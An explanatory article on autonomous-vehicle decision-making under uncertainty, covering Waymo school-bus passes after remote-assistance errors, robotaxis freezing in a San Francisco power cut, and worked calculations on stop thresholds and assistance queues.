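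Other drivers illegally passed a school bus with its stop arms out, and an autonomous car's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The NTSB says an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

A remote helper normally sees the street through the car's own cameras. The helper can't supply what those cameras missed, but can give a second interpretation of the same images. The quality of that interpretation depends on what the helper sees. A still image taken between two flashes could show a bus with its lights dark, although the stop arms might still be visible. A few seconds of live video would show the flashing. If the agent in Michigan had clear video, the more likely causes of the mistake are haste, inattention or a badly designed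 screen.

A second opinion should also be weighed against what the system already had. Suppose the software put the chance of active signals at 90%, and agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. If their mistakes have nothing to do with the software's, a "No" lowers the chance to

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 32%

That is far too high to drive past a bus that children may be getting off. A "No" from another agent would lower it to about 2%, but only if that agent wasn't misled by the same poor picture. In Austin, the car set off after just one "No".

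The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the passing vehicles prompted the question. Other drivers' behaviour is often a useful clue, but here it was misleading because those drivers were breaking the law.

The car could also have learned more by waiting than by asking the agent. It was already stopped, and the bus would eventually fold in its stop arms and drive away. Waiting perhaps a minute would have answered the question. A safer design would let a remote answer make the car more cautious immediately, but would let that answer override a stop for a school bus only if it matched the car's own sensor readings.

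Waymo had already recalled its software in December, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes another illegal pass on 25 March. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has also raised concerns about how companies use remote operators.

### Why stopping isn't always safe

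When an automated vehicle can't or shouldn't continue its trip, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. Some risk remains, and it depends on where the car stops and how it gets there. At 65 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 104 metres to stop. A car that halts in its lane just past a bend can leave the next driver less room than that. Pulling over avoids this danger but requires the car to move, and the Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a woman while pulling over. A stopped car can also block a railway crossing or a fire engine.

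On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several Waymo cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Each car had taken about the most cautious action available to it, but together they made the traffic worse. Stanford CIS notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a street could mean moving particular cars first. Moving cars in the right order is hard for a system that treats every car as independent.

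Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. In one day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. Their requests for confirmation came at about the same time, which created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

A surge in requests can quickly overwhelm the helpers. Suppose 50 helpers each answer two requests a minute. Together they can handle 100 a minute, which is plenty if cars normally send 40. If a power cut raises that to 150, the queue grows by 50 every minute. After 20 minutes, 1,000 cars are waiting and a new request takes 10 minutes to reach a helper. The stopped cars also block others, which may then send requests too. Asking for help works well when problems affect one car at a time, but a power cut can affect the whole fleet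 at once, much as fog can make a camera and a lidar fail together.

Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reports that the company is also updating all its cars to give them more context about regional power cuts. A single dark signal could mean a local fault or a lit lamp that the camera missed, but dark signals are expected when a whole district has no power, so a car with that context has less reason to request help. According to IoT Insider, Waymo also said the power cut had exposed limits in procedures from its early deployment.

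### False stops and missed hazards

If cars ask and stop less often, they will block fewer streets but may miss more real dangers. Suppose one dark junction in 1,000 has a real hazard, so that a fleet meets seven in 7,000 crossings. A cautious setting catches 95% of them and stops needlessly at 2% of the other junctions. On average, it misses about a third of a hazard and makes about 140 needless stops. A bolder setting catches 70% and stops needlessly at 0.2%, so it misses about two hazards and makes about 14 needless stops. The bolder setting is better only if a missed hazard does less harm than about 72 needless stops.

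For a single decision, let F be the cost of a needless stop, H the cost of a missed hazard, and p the chance that there is a hazard. The car should stop if

p > F / (F + H)

If missing a hazard is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should stop whenever p is above 0.1%. If the streets are so congested that a needless stop does ten times as much harm, the threshold rises to about 1%. The right threshold depends on the place and on what the rest of the fleet is doing, so a fixed one will sometimes be wrong.

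Often the system can avoid the choice by finding a cheap way to learn more:

| Situation | Harm from stopping needlessly | Harm from wrongly going on | Cheap way to learn more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A school bus, with the car already stopped | A short delay | Hitting a child | Wait until the stop arms fold in |
| A dark traffic signal | A blocked junction, possibly many at once | A collision with cross traffic | Edge forward and check for cross traffic |
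| A collision with a person who is no longer in view | A blocked lane | Dragging the person | Stay still while someone checks |
| A poor view on a fast road | A crash from behind | Hitting a stopped vehicle | Slow down gradually and leave at the next exit |

A company faces a similar choice for its whole fleet. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what should make a company suspend its service when it has proof that its cars are breaking a traffic law. Austin's school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during the hours when school buses were running, and Waymo refused. Koopman points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars. Waymo would have lost some rides by pausing for those few hours a day, but each illegal pass of a school bus put children at risk. A fleet that stays in its depot also doesn't block anybody's way, unlike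 a car in a power cut.
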